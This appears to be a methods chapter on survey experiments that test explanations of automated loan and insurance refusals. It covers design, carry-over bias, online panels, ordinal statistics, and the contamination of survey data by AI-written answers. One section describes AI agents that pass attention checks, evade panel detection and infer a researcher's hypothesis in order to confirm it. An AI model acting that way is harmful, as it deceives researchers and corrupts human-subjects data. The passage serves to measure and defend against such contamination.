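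A much larger test gave more reason to worry about bias. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran six experiments in each of three American samples, with 13,163 people in total. When people answered twice, the effect was smaller in 16 of the 18 comparisons, by 20% on average, and standard errors typically fell by half.

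Collecting two answers per person can give a more accurate estimate even if it shrinks the measured effect by a fifth, because it also halves the standard error. Let *s* be the standard error with one answer per person and τ the true effect. The expected squared error is s² with one answer and (0.2τ)² + (s/2)² with two, so two answers are better as long as τ is below about 4.3 times *s*. With 65 people per group, that limit is about 0.76 standard deviations, and a larger effect would show up clearly in either design.

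This calculation assumes that people respond to explanations as they do to political questions, which is doubtful. Three of the experiments by Jordan and colleagues measured an opinion before and after a single message, and the other three used two wordings, often with other questions in between. People in such experiments may want to seem consistent, which shrinks the differences between their answers. Reading four letters about the same applicant encourages comparison, which could enlarge those differences.

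Putting the letters in random order doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose that people who have read nothing else rate the sensitivity letter 0.3 points above the case-based one. Having read the sensitivity letter makes the case-based letter seem 0.4 points worse, and having read the case-based letter makes the sensitivity letter seem 0.2 points better. The difference between the letters is then 0.9 points among second ratings, and 0.6 points over both positions, twice what it was for people with nothing to compare. In the general form given by Liu and Zhang,

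pooled estimate = true effect + (carry-over after version A − carry-over after version B) / 2

Randomising the order removes the bias only if both versions shift the next rating by the same amount in the same direction. Tiredness might do that, but contrast raises the rating of the better letter and lowers the rating of the worse one.

Researchers often test for carry-over and combine all the ratings if they find none. Liu and Zhang show that these tests are weak. The welfare study had 80% power to detect an effect of 0.20 points, but a difference in carry-over had to reach 0.34 points to be detected with the same power. When they simulated combining ratings only after a test found no carry-over, the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect as little as 43% of the time. They recommend reporting how large the difference in carry-over would have to be to overturn the result. Participants'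 first ratings form a valid between-subjects experiment by themselves, so researchers can always report those separately.

Respondents who see several versions can also guess more easily what a study is about, and may then give the answers they think the researchers want, which is called a demand effect. Someone who reads about the same person being refused four times, each time with a different explanation, will probably realise that the explanations matter and may exaggerate small differences to be helpful. Researchers can ask respondents at the end what they thought the study was testing. A better check is to tell a random subset what result the researchers expect and see whether that group's ratings move in that direction.

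For some factors, showing each person several conditions is too risky. List notes that people who see several conditions tend to follow social norms more closely. A respondent who reads about a man who was refused and an otherwise identical woman who was refused will probably rate both refusals alike, even if they would have rated them differently when seen separately. A survey on gender bias should therefore show each person only one of the two cases.

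### The two studies by Binns and colleagues

Binns and colleagues found only two significant differences between styles in the between-subjects study. One was in ratings of whether the process was fair, for loans, F(3, 258) = 2.71, p = 0.046. The other was in ratings of whether the factors were appropriate, F(3, 258) = 5.35, p = 0.001, though Binns and colleagues do not say in which context. Five statements and four contexts allow up to 20 tests, and chance alone would produce a p-value below 0.05 in about one of every 20. The result for appropriate factors is harder to attribute to chance.

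Significant differences were much more common in the within-subjects study:

| Statement | Loans | Insurance |
|---|---|---|
| The process was fair | F(3, 260) = 7.52, p < 0.001 | F(3, 260) = 4.5, p = 0.004 |
| The factors were appropriate | F(3, 260) = 3.31, p = 0.02 | F(3, 260) = 6.44, p = 0.0003 |
| The person deserved the outcome | F(3, 260) = 7.31, p = 0.0001 | Not significant |

Binns and colleagues report that explanation style had significant effects on all questions in both contexts, which contradicts their statement that deservedness differed only for loans. They give no test results for agreement or understanding. Case-based explanations did worst, scoring consistently below sensitivity explanations on all three statements (for deservedness, only in the loan cases) and occasionally below the other styles in follow-up comparisons using Tukey's test. This fits the lab study, in which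 people objected to judging one person by what another had done. A demand effect could have enlarged the differences, but it wouldn't by itself explain why case-based explanations came last.

Binns and colleagues don't describe this part of their analysis, but the degrees of freedom (the numbers in brackets after F) suggest that it treated each person's four ratings as independent. Four styles and 65 people make 260 ratings per context. Treating them all as independent gives 3 and 256 degrees of freedom, close to the reported 3 and 260. A repeated-measures analysis, which takes account of who gave each rating, would give 3 and (4 − 1) × (65 − 1) = 192.

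If that inference is correct, the tests were probably too strict. The difference between two styles' averages has a variance of 2σ²/65 if ratings with variance σ² are independent, but 2σ²(1 − r)/65 if each person's ratings correlate at *r*. With a correlation of 0.5, the ordinary analysis overstates this variance by a factor of two, and the correct F would be about twice as large. The significant results would remain significant, and the insurance result for deservedness might become so. A negative correlation would make the tests too lenient. That is less likely, because some people rate nearly everything harshly, but it could happen if people contrasted the letters so strongly that they marked one down whenever they marked another up.

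The same inference makes it less likely that the within-subjects study found more differences only because it was more precise. Each style received about 65 scores in both studies, and an analysis that treats ratings as independent loses the extra precision of a within-subjects design. The differences themselves seem to have been larger. In ratings of how fair the loan process was, style accounts for about 3% of the variation in the between-subjects study and 8% in the within-subjects one, calculated from the F values.

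### Habituation or comparison

Binns and colleagues suggest that people who see the same style again and again get used to it and pay more attention to the details of each case. They also suggest that differences between styles become more noticeable when people can compare them. The two ideas are compatible, but they make different predictions about when the styles should differ:

| | First case, one style per person | Twelfth case, one style per person | First of four styles | Last of four styles |
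|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation only | Clear difference | Little difference | Clear difference | Clear difference |
| Comparison only | Little difference | Little difference | Little difference | Clear difference |

Sorting the ratings by position could therefore separate them, but Binns and colleagues don't report ratings this way. Their data would have given only a rough answer, because the first ratings in the within-subjects study come from about 16 people per explanation style, enough to detect a difference of about one standard deviation. A new study could give some people a single case with a single explanation, others 12 cases in one style, and others four styles of explanation for one applicant.

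Binns and colleagues also propose that people have firm opinions about which inputs a company may use, so how an explanation presents those inputs matters little. This could well explain the weak effects in the between-subjects study, but not the stronger effects in the other study, where the scenarios also listed the applicant's details.

The contrast between the two sets of results is also smaller than it appears. Only the between-subjects study included promotions and frozen accounts. For the fairness of the loan process, both studies found a significant difference. Binns and colleagues did not compare the designs in one statistical test, so part of the gap between 3% and 8% could be chance. Testing directly for an interaction, meaning that the effect of style depends on the design, would require far more than 65 people per group.

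The stories also differed, because respondents in the within-subjects study read about several lenders refusing the same person. By the fourth refusal, they may have thought that so many lenders were unlikely to all be wrong, or become annoyed on the applicant's behalf. Random order spreads these reactions evenly across the styles, but it doesn't make the fourth refusal equivalent to a single one.

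### Which design resembles a real refusal

A between-subjects design, in which each participant sees only one condition, is more realistic because someone who applies to one bank gets one letter. Reading 12 letters in the same style about 12 different people is closer to the job of an employee who handles complaints for the bank. A survey about a single refusal should therefore show each participant one case, and researchers then have to recruit enough people to make up for the lost ratings.

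Someone who shops around for a loan or car insurance may get several explanations, as respondents did in the within-subjects study. Binns and colleagues think that one-off encounters are more common but that a careful borrower might well compare explanations. They left promotions and frozen accounts out of this study because they could not make it realistic for one person to get four explanations of the same decision. An employee has one employer, and only the bank that holds an account can freeze it. For such decisions, an explanation style that does better in a side-by-side comparison may make no difference to a person who sees only that style.

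Banks and regulators choosing a standard refusal letter usually compare several drafts, and they may pick the one whose advantages stand out most next to the others. Before adopting it, they could have a separate group of customers rate each draft, so that no customer sees more than one.

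## Recruiting respondents online and checking the data

Random assignment makes the groups in a survey comparable, but all of them may still differ from the public. A survey that shows each person a single refusal needs hundreds of people, and most researchers recruit them on websites where members answer surveys for money. Members of these sites tend to know more about AI than most people. Some click through without reading, and some have a chatbot write their answers.

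### Where the respondents come from

On MTurk, a researcher posts a task with a price, eligible workers complete it, and the researcher approves or rejects their submissions. Researchers usually screen workers by their approval record. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) accepted only Americans with an approval rate above 98% and paid them $1.25 for a five-minute survey.

Prolific mainly serves researchers and shows its members the studies they qualify for. According to Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, the company verifies identity documents, runs more than 110 screening checks and credits researchers with double the cost of any submission that comes from an AI agent. But it gives this credit only if its own software flags the submission.

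Commercial opt-in panels sign people up through advertisements and websites, usually in return for points, vouchers or small payments. Marketplaces pool the members of many panels, so a researcher may not know which panel a respondent came from.

In a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as home addresses. Everyone on the list has a known chance of selection, and nobody can volunteer. This also leaves little to gain from fraud. Members of the Pew Research Center's probability panel have one account each and take fewer than two surveys a month, for about $11 each, so someone who had AI answer them would earn about $22 a month. Pew calculates that five fake accounts on opt-in sites, each taking 200 surveys a day at $1 per survey, could in theory earn $30,000 a month. But probability samples are expensive, and many of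 the people selected decline to take part.

### What quotas and weights can repair

A quota fixes how many respondents of each kind a survey admits, for example equal numbers of men and women. Weighting makes a similar correction afterwards, by counting each answer in proportion to

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

Suppose 40% of the population and 60% of a sample are graduates. Each graduate's answer gets a weight of 0.67 and everyone else's a weight of 1.5. In the population, graduates would rate an automated refusal 2.8 for fairness and others would rate it 2.4, for an average of 2.56. But platform members are more used to AI, and both graduates and non-graduates among them rate the refusal 0.3 points higher. The sample average is 2.94 before weighting and 2.86 after. Weighting removes the 0.08-point error due to education but leaves the 0.30-point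 error from using platform members.

A comparison of two American samples suggests that the remaining error can be considerable. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) asked the same questions about AI to 1,510 people recruited through Prolific's "Representative Sample" option and 1,099 people from commercial panels. They matched the panel sample to the census on more characteristics than the Prolific sample.

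| | Prolific | Census-matched panels |
|---|---|---|
| Had talked with a robot or AI | 64% | 29% |
| Had none of the listed experiences with AI | 16% | 48% |
| Worked with AI | 31% | 19% |
| Not religious | 36% | 22% |
| Would ban the development of sentient AI (weighted) | 57% | 66% |

The two samples' answers differed significantly on 82% of the questions, though with samples this large even small differences are statistically significant. Prolific members saw less risk in AI. Pauketat and colleagues found that differences in familiarity with AI and in demographics didn't reliably explain much of this gap, and adjusting for the measured differences would often have made it larger. The second sample also came from opt-in panels, so the comparison doesn't show how far either sample's answers were from the public's. Most of the questions were about the moral status and risks of AI, and the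 samples may differ less in their opinions on loan refusals.

An unrepresentative sample is less of a problem for an experiment than for a poll, because a bias that raises both groups' ratings equally cancels out when they are compared. The sample still matters if the size of the effect depends on what makes the sample unusual. Suppose an explanation raises ratings by 0.5 points among people who have talked with an AI and by 0.1 among people who haven't. With the shares in the table, the average effect would be 0.36 points on Prolific and 0.22 in the other sample.

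Respondents' experience with surveys is even harder to correct for. Stanford's business school describes a survey of about 800 Prolific members in which 40% had taken at least seven surveys in the previous 24 hours. People with that much practice may recognise an attention check or guess which sentence the researcher has varied. Weighting can't remove this effect, because it counts underrepresented people more heavily, and a platform has hardly any members who never take surveys.

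### Which platforms give better data

Prolific and CloudResearch, a company that vets survey-takers, usually do well in comparisons of data quality. In *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023) found that participants from these two services paid more attention and gave more meaningful answers than students or participants from MTurk or a panel run by the survey company Qualtrics.

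Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 people from ten platforms. Platforms that recruit their own members gave the best data, followed by hybrids and then marketplaces. The first group was also the cheapest once the researchers had discarded poor answers. Prolific, which belongs to that group, funded the study and employs Gordon, but the result is in line with the earlier one.

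*A Crisis of Unverifiable Data* reports much less favourable results for Prolific. It uses internet (IP) addresses, which roughly indicate where a connection comes from, to identify suspicious respondents. In data from late 2024 and early 2025, this analysis flagged up to about 40% of Prolific respondents, although five standard quality checks had found nothing wrong. Prolific also did worse than CloudResearch's Connect platform and a Qualtrics panel. A suspicious address doesn't prove fraud, since some people hide their location for privacy. But if many respondents in a survey of British borrowers live outside Britain, the results won't represent British borrowers, however carefully the respondents answer.

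Something like this happened on MTurk, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, and colleagues investigated accounts with a history of bad data between 2018 and 2023. When shown pictures of things that have different names in American and Indian English, 96% of these respondents gave the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an aubergine. The researchers then interviewed some of them by video and found people with poor English who were answering surveys for money.

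These problems cast some doubt on older MTurk studies, including Lee's experiment on managers and algorithms. But all of Lee's respondents passed the manipulation check by correctly identifying whether a human or an algorithm had made the decision. Ten people guessing would all be right only about once in a thousand tries, so Lee's sample probably contained few people who hadn't read the scenario.

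### Checking individual respondents

An attention check typically tells respondents to tick a particular answer. Conscientious people sometimes fail one, so excluding everyone who makes a single mistake discards useful answers. Another kind asks about something impossible, such as a meal at a restaurant that doesn't exist, to find people who say yes to everything. Their agreement bias can inflate fairness ratings.

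Many researchers also exclude people who finish too quickly. Respondents in the between-subjects study by Binns and colleagues spent an average of about 38 seconds on each case and its ratings. A limit set at a third of that average would exclude anyone who spent less than about 13 seconds per case. Speed limits do little to catch AI-written answers. In the study by Xu and Malkin, people suspected of using AI took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else, although the difference was not significant.

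Researchers look for duplicates by checking for several submissions from the same or closely related IP addresses. Xu and Malkin found such matches for 40.8% of their MTurk respondents and none of their Prolific respondents. Flatmates and colleagues can share an address, so a match is a reason to look more closely, not proof of a duplicate.

Open questions are harder to answer well without reading. Xu and Malkin asked "What's the shape of a red ball?" and got answers of more than one word from 41% of suspected AI users and 6% of the others. They also disabled copying and pasting on MTurk to prevent AI use. Suspected AI use fell, but 29.4% of respondents gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an opinion.

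In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) compared three ways of screening 11,114 American opt-in respondents: trap questions, a commercial prescreening system and matching names to a national voter file. Removing bogus respondents generally improved the data, but no method was reliable on its own. Matching to the voter file increased error because it removed genuine respondents. A strict screen can therefore make a sample worse if the people it wrongly removes have different opinions from the people it keeps.

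### Excluding people after the manipulation

The timing of a check also matters, because if respondents have already read their version of the scenario, the version can affect who passes. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 200 people to read a refusal letter with either no explanation or a long one. In each group, half read carefully and rate the refusal 2.4, while the other half are in a hurry and rate it 3.0. The explanation changes nobody's rating. Everyone then answers a question about their letter. The short letter is easy to remember, but most of the hurried readers skim the long one and fail.

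| | No explanation | Long explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Careful readers who pass | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Hurried readers who pass | 50 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Average rating, everyone | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Average rating, those who pass | 2.7 | 2.5 |

The exclusion creates an effect of −0.2 points where there was none. Random assignment made the two groups alike, and the check then removed hurried people from only one. The difference in pass rates, 100% against 60%, is a warning sign. Equal pass rates would be less alarming but wouldn't rule out the problem, because different kinds of people could fail in each group.

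Researchers can avoid this by putting the check before the scenario, when the condition can't yet affect the answer. They can still ask about the letter afterwards, as long as the main analysis includes everyone. To estimate the effect on people who read the explanation, they can divide the overall effect by the share who read it, provided they can assume the explanation has no effect on people who don't. For example, if the overall effect is 0.18 and 60% of people read the explanation, the estimated effect on readers is 0.30.

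Excluding AI-written answers carries the same risk, because the open question that reveals them usually comes after the scenario. If a long explanation leads more people to use a chatbot, removing their answers makes the groups less comparable. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers. Of these, 44 had noticed some answers written by AI, and 25 of those 44 had excluded them.

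### How many answers come from AI

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) describes a program that completes surveys by itself. It answers as an invented person of a given age, education and income, using OpenAI's o4-mini, a model since overtaken by far more capable ones. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It also interpreted short scenarios well enough to pass a manipulation check. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a human.

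Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that this evidence concerns only one of three uses of AI in surveys: people can use AI to help with their answers, a person can give an agent a link to a survey to complete, or agents can operate by themselves inside a managed panel. Westwood showed that an agent can complete a survey, but to operate in a panel it would also have to open an account, build a credible history and evade the platform's checks on devices and behaviour across many surveys. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that nobody can verify the results because Westwood withheld the program's code. One of the five researchers works for Prolific, and another used to advise it. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

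They are right that passing a survey's checks is different from infiltrating a panel, but their reply contains no evidence that panels catch such agents. The study by Gordon and colleagues provides some. Their detection tool flagged 11–16% of MTurk submissions and at most 1% on every other platform. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a test in which the tool identified all 125 surveys completed by agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. The flagged MTurk answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, like those of older scripted bots, whereas modern chatbots did better than humans on nearly every measure. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial interest and doesn't let outsiders examine the tool, but outsiders can't test Westwood's software either.

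A similar argument in early 2026 ended in partial agreement. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) reported unusual response times in one of their own Prolific datasets and suspected bots, in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* Chetverikov (2026) reanalysed the data in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, compared them with results from a similar offline task, and found the suspicion unfounded. Van der Stigchel and colleagues accept in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that the response times didn't prove their case. They still warn that bots threaten online studies, and provide videos of bots completing three typical experiments.

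Other researchers have tried to count AI-assisted answers directly. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Guntuku (2026) matched 712,930 submissions by survey workers with ChatGPT histories the workers had donated. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* uses keystroke records to find answers that people could not have typed themselves. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave respondents on seven platforms tests designed to tell AI agents from people.

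| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guntuku | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research* | Prolific participants with outsourced answers, 2025 | About 9% |
| Xu and Malkin | Participants suspected of using AI, 2025 | 8% on Prolific, 83.7% on MTurk |
| Gordon and colleagues | Submissions flagged as automated | 11–16% on MTurk, at most 1% elsewhere |
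| Zhang and colleagues | Participants who failed tests for AI | 6% to 41%, depending on the platform |

Some of these results conflict less than they appear to. The 1% figure covers every kind of study, while the 9% figure comes from studies with open questions, where a chatbot is most useful. Many people may also use AI only occasionally. Of the workers whose histories Guntuku examined, 68% had used it at least once, but 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. These workers had volunteered their histories, and people with more to hide may have declined.

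The gap between Gordon and colleagues' results and Zhang and colleagues' is harder to explain. On Prolific, 6% of respondents failed, but so did 2.4% of people tested in person. If people online make mistakes at the same rate as those tested in person and agents always fail, about 3.7% of the Prolific respondents were agents. If people online fail 6% of the time because they are tired, there may have been none. The other tool raised no false alarms among 124 humans, but that is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.4%. Neither study rules out a few agents on Prolific, but both found far more suspicious submissions on MTurk. CloudResearch now says it has caught some agents too, and Robinson, in *The Bots Have Arrived*, puts them at less than 0.1% of the company's traffic.

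### When contamination matters

A small share of AI-generated answers can matter more in a survey about AI than in one about an unrelated topic, because people who let a chatbot answer for them probably trust such systems more than average. Researchers who keep these answers record a chatbot's output as human judgement, but excluding them removes some of the people most comfortable with automation.

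Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI users differed from other respondents in their opinions on six of nine questions about drones and privacy. For example, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in places such as bedrooms. But 41 of the 46 suspected users came from MTurk, while nearly all other respondents came from Prolific, so the difference could have more to do with the platform than with AI. Some suspected users may also have clicked at random.

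The effect on an experiment depends on whether AI answers vary with the condition. Let *c* be the share of AI answers in each group, τ the true effect on people and δ the difference between conditions in the AI answers. Then

observed effect = (1 − c) × τ + c × δ

If the AI answers are the same in both conditions, δ is zero and the measured effect shrinks. With 10% AI answers, a true effect of 0.30 points is measured as 0.27. The simulations in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research* similarly suggest that contamination of about 9% can shrink effects by 10% and increase the sample needed by up to 30%.

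AI answers can also create a false effect. Westwood found that the program could infer a researcher's hypothesis and produce answers to confirm it. If it rated an explained refusal one point higher than an unexplained one and people rated both the same, a sample with 10% AI answers would show an effect of 0.10 points. A false effect can also appear if respondents use AI more in one condition than in the other. Suppose people give both versions 2.5 and a chatbot gives both 3.5, but 20% of respondents use a chatbot after the long explanation and 5% after the short refusal. The explanation then appears to raise ratings by 0.15 points. Random noise would usually hide that difference in a study with 65 people per group, but researchers with a sample of several thousand could report it as a finding.

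Checks on open answers would miss much of the AI-assisted responding. In the data Guntuku collected, half the AI-assisted submissions involved questions with fixed answer options, the format of nearly every fairness rating.

### Language models as substitute respondents

Some researchers use AI answers on purpose. They describe a person to a language model, have it answer as that person, and repeat this for a whole simulated sample. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, 2024) had ChatGPT answer as each of 7,530 real participants in a US election survey, rating how warmly that person felt towards social and political groups. The simulated averages were close to the human ones, but the simulated answers varied less. When the researchers used the simulated answers to estimate how feelings depended on characteristics such as age and party, 48% of the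 estimates differed significantly from the human results, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. The same instructions also gave different results three months later.

That model is long out of date, but newer tests have found similar problems. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew study, found that simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, found that simulated results came within about two percentage points of real polls on familiar questions, such as approval of Donald Trump, but differed by up to 12.8 points on newer ones. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

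Detailed descriptions of people don't always help either. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports a comparison with 996 Americans in which simulating individuals from their demographics tripled the error in the spread of answers, compared with asking the model to estimate the overall results. Prolific and Verasight, which published the work by Morris and colleagues, both sell access to human respondents, so they have a reason to welcome such findings. However, Pew's results support the same conclusion, and Pew doesn't sell respondents.

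The evidence on treatment effects is more encouraging. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average effects across 70 American experiments, after adjustment for measurement error. A model can do well on this measure by predicting which treatments have larger effects, even if it gets their sizes wrong. Anthis and colleagues also cite simulations based on long interviews with 1,052 people. These predicted the interviewees' survey answers 85% as well as the interviewees' own answers from two weeks earlier did. Anthis and colleagues recommend simulated respondents for pilot studies, where a false lead does little harm.

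A researcher could therefore use a model to compare ten draft explanations and then test the best two on people. The simulated ratings shouldn't go into a significance test. If their standard deviation is half that of human ratings, the standard error will be half what it should be. The researcher can also make the standard error as small as they like by generating more simulated respondents, without learning more about what people think.

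## Analysing ordered answers

Survey software stores each answer as a number, for instance 1 for "strongly disagree" and 5 for "strongly agree". The numbers rank the answers from least to most favourable but do not measure the distances between them. The step from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree" may therefore differ in size from the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree". Statisticians call such answers ordinal. Measurements with equal steps, such as temperatures in degrees, are metric.

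The difference matters when researchers average the answers. Suppose two groups read different letters refusing Tomasz a loan and rate the statement "The decision-making process was fair". In the first group, 40% answer 1 and 60% answer 4, so the mean is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8. In the second group, everyone answers 3, so the mean is 3.0. The second letter has the higher mean, although 60% of the first group agree that the process was fair and nobody in the second group does.

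The second letter has the higher mean only because all steps on the scale are scored as equal. If the step from 3 to 4 is actually more than a third larger than the others, the first letter rates higher on average.

### When the size of the steps matters

Researchers can check whether a comparison has this weakness by adding up the answers from the bottom of the scale:

| Share answering at or below | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
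|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Second letter | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Let C<sub>1</sub>(k) and C<sub>2</sub>(k) be the shares in the two rows and d<sub>k</sub> the size of the step from k to k + 1. Then

mean<sub>1</sub> − mean<sub>2</sub> = Σ d<sub>k</sub> × (C<sub>2</sub>(k) − C<sub>1</sub>(k))

With equal steps this gives −0.4 − 0.4 + 0.6 + 0 = −0.2. The terms have different signs, so the result depends on which steps are large. If all the nonzero terms had the same sign, no choice of step sizes could reverse the difference.

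To measure how unequal the steps are in practice, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked people in the US and UK to use sliders to show the distances between the points of an 11-point life-satisfaction scale. On an index from 0 (equal steps) to 1 (the whole scale is a single jump), respondents who passed the checks averaged 0.17. Widening one step by a third, as in Tomasz's example, gives an index of only about 0.08, so a rather ordinary departure from equal steps would be enough to reverse the comparison in that example.

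Most published results are more robust. Kaiser and Lepinteur recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. Some rescaling of the answers could reverse the sign of about 60% of the estimates, but a rescaling no more uneven than what people reported could reverse only 25%. Such a rescaling almost never reversed the papers' main findings that were significant at the 5% level. Significance was less robust than sign, and results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 often lost it.

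Those scales are mostly longer and cover another subject, but they suggest how to read the between-subjects results of Binns and colleagues. The effect of explanation style on how fair the loan process seemed (p = 0.046) might not remain significant if the steps between answers were spaced slightly differently, while the effect on whether the factors seemed appropriate (p = 0.001) probably would. Ratios between effects also depend on the steps being equal. One example is the finding by Wang and colleagues that failing lowered perceived fairness about 2.6 times as much as a biased error table did.

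### The case for t-tests and analysis of variance

Most researchers calculate means anyway. A t-test divides the difference between two means by its standard error. Analysis of variance, or ANOVA, extends this to several groups by comparing how much the group means vary with how much people within a group vary. With *n* people in every group,

F = n × variance of the group means / average variance within groups

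Suppose four explanation styles, with 65 people each, have mean ratings of 2.7, 2.8, 2.9 and 3.2, and ratings within each group have a variance of 1. The variance of the four means is 0.047, so F = 65 × 0.047 / 1 ≈ 3.0. If style made no difference, F would average close to 1 and would be this large or larger about 3% of the time.

Binns and colleagues used ANOVA and defended the choice in a footnote. They cited literature that finds these tests robust with Likert data, and quoted its conclusion that "parametric methods can be utilized without concern for 'getting the wrong answer'". Parametric methods assume a particular shape for the data, usually a bell curve. Norman (2010) takes the same position, and *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) names Norman as a defender of the practice.

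There are good reasons to compare ratings with a t-test. The test depends on the means, and the mean of 65 ratings from 1 to 5 very nearly follows a bell curve, even though single ratings can't. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) argues that the assumptions behind statistical tests rarely concern whether data are ordinal or metric, and that researchers should examine the actual assumptions instead. In simulations reported in *Power Properties of Ordinal Regression Models for Likert Type Data*, the t-test detected differences on 5-point items more often than a rank test did, even when the ratings were skewed. A model made for ordinal data did best, as expected, because the same kind of model had generated the data. With 30 people per group, the methods hardly differed.

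If participants are randomly assigned and an explanation changes nobody's answer, both groups' answers come from the same distribution, so their means will differ only by chance, however unequal the steps between answers are. A significant t-test is therefore decent evidence that the explanation changed the answers somehow, but not necessarily that it made people think better of the decision.

### The case against

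Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, looked at articles in three psychology journals that mentioned "Likert" and found that every article that analysed ordinal data had treated the data as metric. They showed that this can produce false alarms, missed effects and even reversed effects.

The trouble usually starts when two groups differ in how much their members disagree. Imagine that everyone has an underlying opinion of the refusal, measured on a continuous scale, and answers 1 if it is below 0, 2 if it is between 0 and 1, 3 between 1 and 2, 4 between 2 and 3, and 5 above that. Without an explanation, opinions have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The explanation pleases some readers and annoys others, which raises the standard deviation to 2. The last three rows show what happens if it also changes the average opinion by different amounts:

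| | Average opinion | Standard deviation | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0 | 1 | 1.68 |
| False alarm | 0 | 2 | 2.03 |
| Reversed effect | −0.2 | 2 | 1.92 |
| Missed effect | −0.7 | 2 | 1.68 |

In the second row, the explanation leaves average opinion unchanged, but the mean rating rises by 0.35 because people it pleased move up to 4 or 5, while many people it annoyed were already at 1 and can't go lower. In the third row, average opinion gets worse and the mean rating still rises.

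Whether these are errors depends on what the researcher wants to know. In the second row, the share of people who agree that the process was fair rises from 2% to 16%, and a bank might care more about that than about an average that nobody can observe. The underlying opinions of the people who answered 1 are also guesswork, because the model infers how unhappy they are from everyone else's answers by assuming that opinions follow a bell curve.

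A reader raised a similar objection to *Which movie (treatment, group) is better?* (2018), a blog post about the same work. The post compares two films whose star ratings lead to opposite conclusions under a t-test and an ordinal model. The reader would have picked the film that the ordinal model ranked lower, because it had fewer one-star ratings and more four-star ones. The reply conceded that both the average underlying opinion and the spread are informative about a film's quality.

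Interactions are a more serious problem for surveys about machines, and Liddell and Kruschke found all three kinds of error there as well. Take the same cut-offs and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose opinions of a machine's refusal average −0.5, opinions of a human's average 1, and an explanation improves both by 0.5. The machine's mean rating rises by 0.30 and the human's by 0.48, so explanations seem to help humans more. In fact the machine just started nearer the bottom of the scale, where the same improvement changes fewer answers. (In the Austrian job-rejection experiment the AI recruiter started lower and still gained more, so this can't explain that result.)

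A t-test or ANOVA is therefore reasonable when the groups are fairly large, few answers are at either end of the scale, the spread is similar in every group and the cumulative shares don't cross. An ordinal model is better when respondents strongly dislike nearly every case (as they often do with refusals), when an explanation might divide them, or when the claim concerns an interaction.

### Averaging several items

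Many researchers accept that a single item is ordinal but treat the mean of several items as metric. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) reports that experts still disagree about this. Averaging can at least bring the distribution of scores much closer to a bell curve, because five items with five points each have 21 possible means, while a single item has only five possible answers.

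Averaging several items does little to correct compression at the ends of the scale. If five items all behave like the one in the false-alarm row, each mean rating rises by 0.35, and so does their average. Because averaging also reduces noise, the false alarm becomes more likely to reach significance. Liddell and Kruschke conclude that averaging doesn't lessen the problem. That seems too strong if the items differ in how easy they are to agree with, since people who give one item the lowest rating may still have room to move on another. But a scale made of five near-synonyms for "fair" won't benefit much.

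### Rank tests

Rank tests use only the order of the answers. The Mann–Whitney test, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, compares two separate groups. It in effect pairs every person in one group with every person in the other and counts how often the first gives the higher rating, with a tie counting as half:

P(first higher) + ½ × P(tie)

If the groups don't differ, a randomly chosen answer from the first group should be higher than one from the second about 50% of the time, counting ties as half. For the two letters to Tomasz the figure is 60%, because every 4 in the first group is higher than every answer in the second, and every 1 is lower. With 65 people per group, the rank test gives a result in favour of the first letter (p ≈ 0.03), while a t-test on the same answers gives a weak result in favour of the second (p ≈ 0.28). The tests disagree because the t-test counts a 1 as two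 steps below a 3, while the rank test only counts it as lower.

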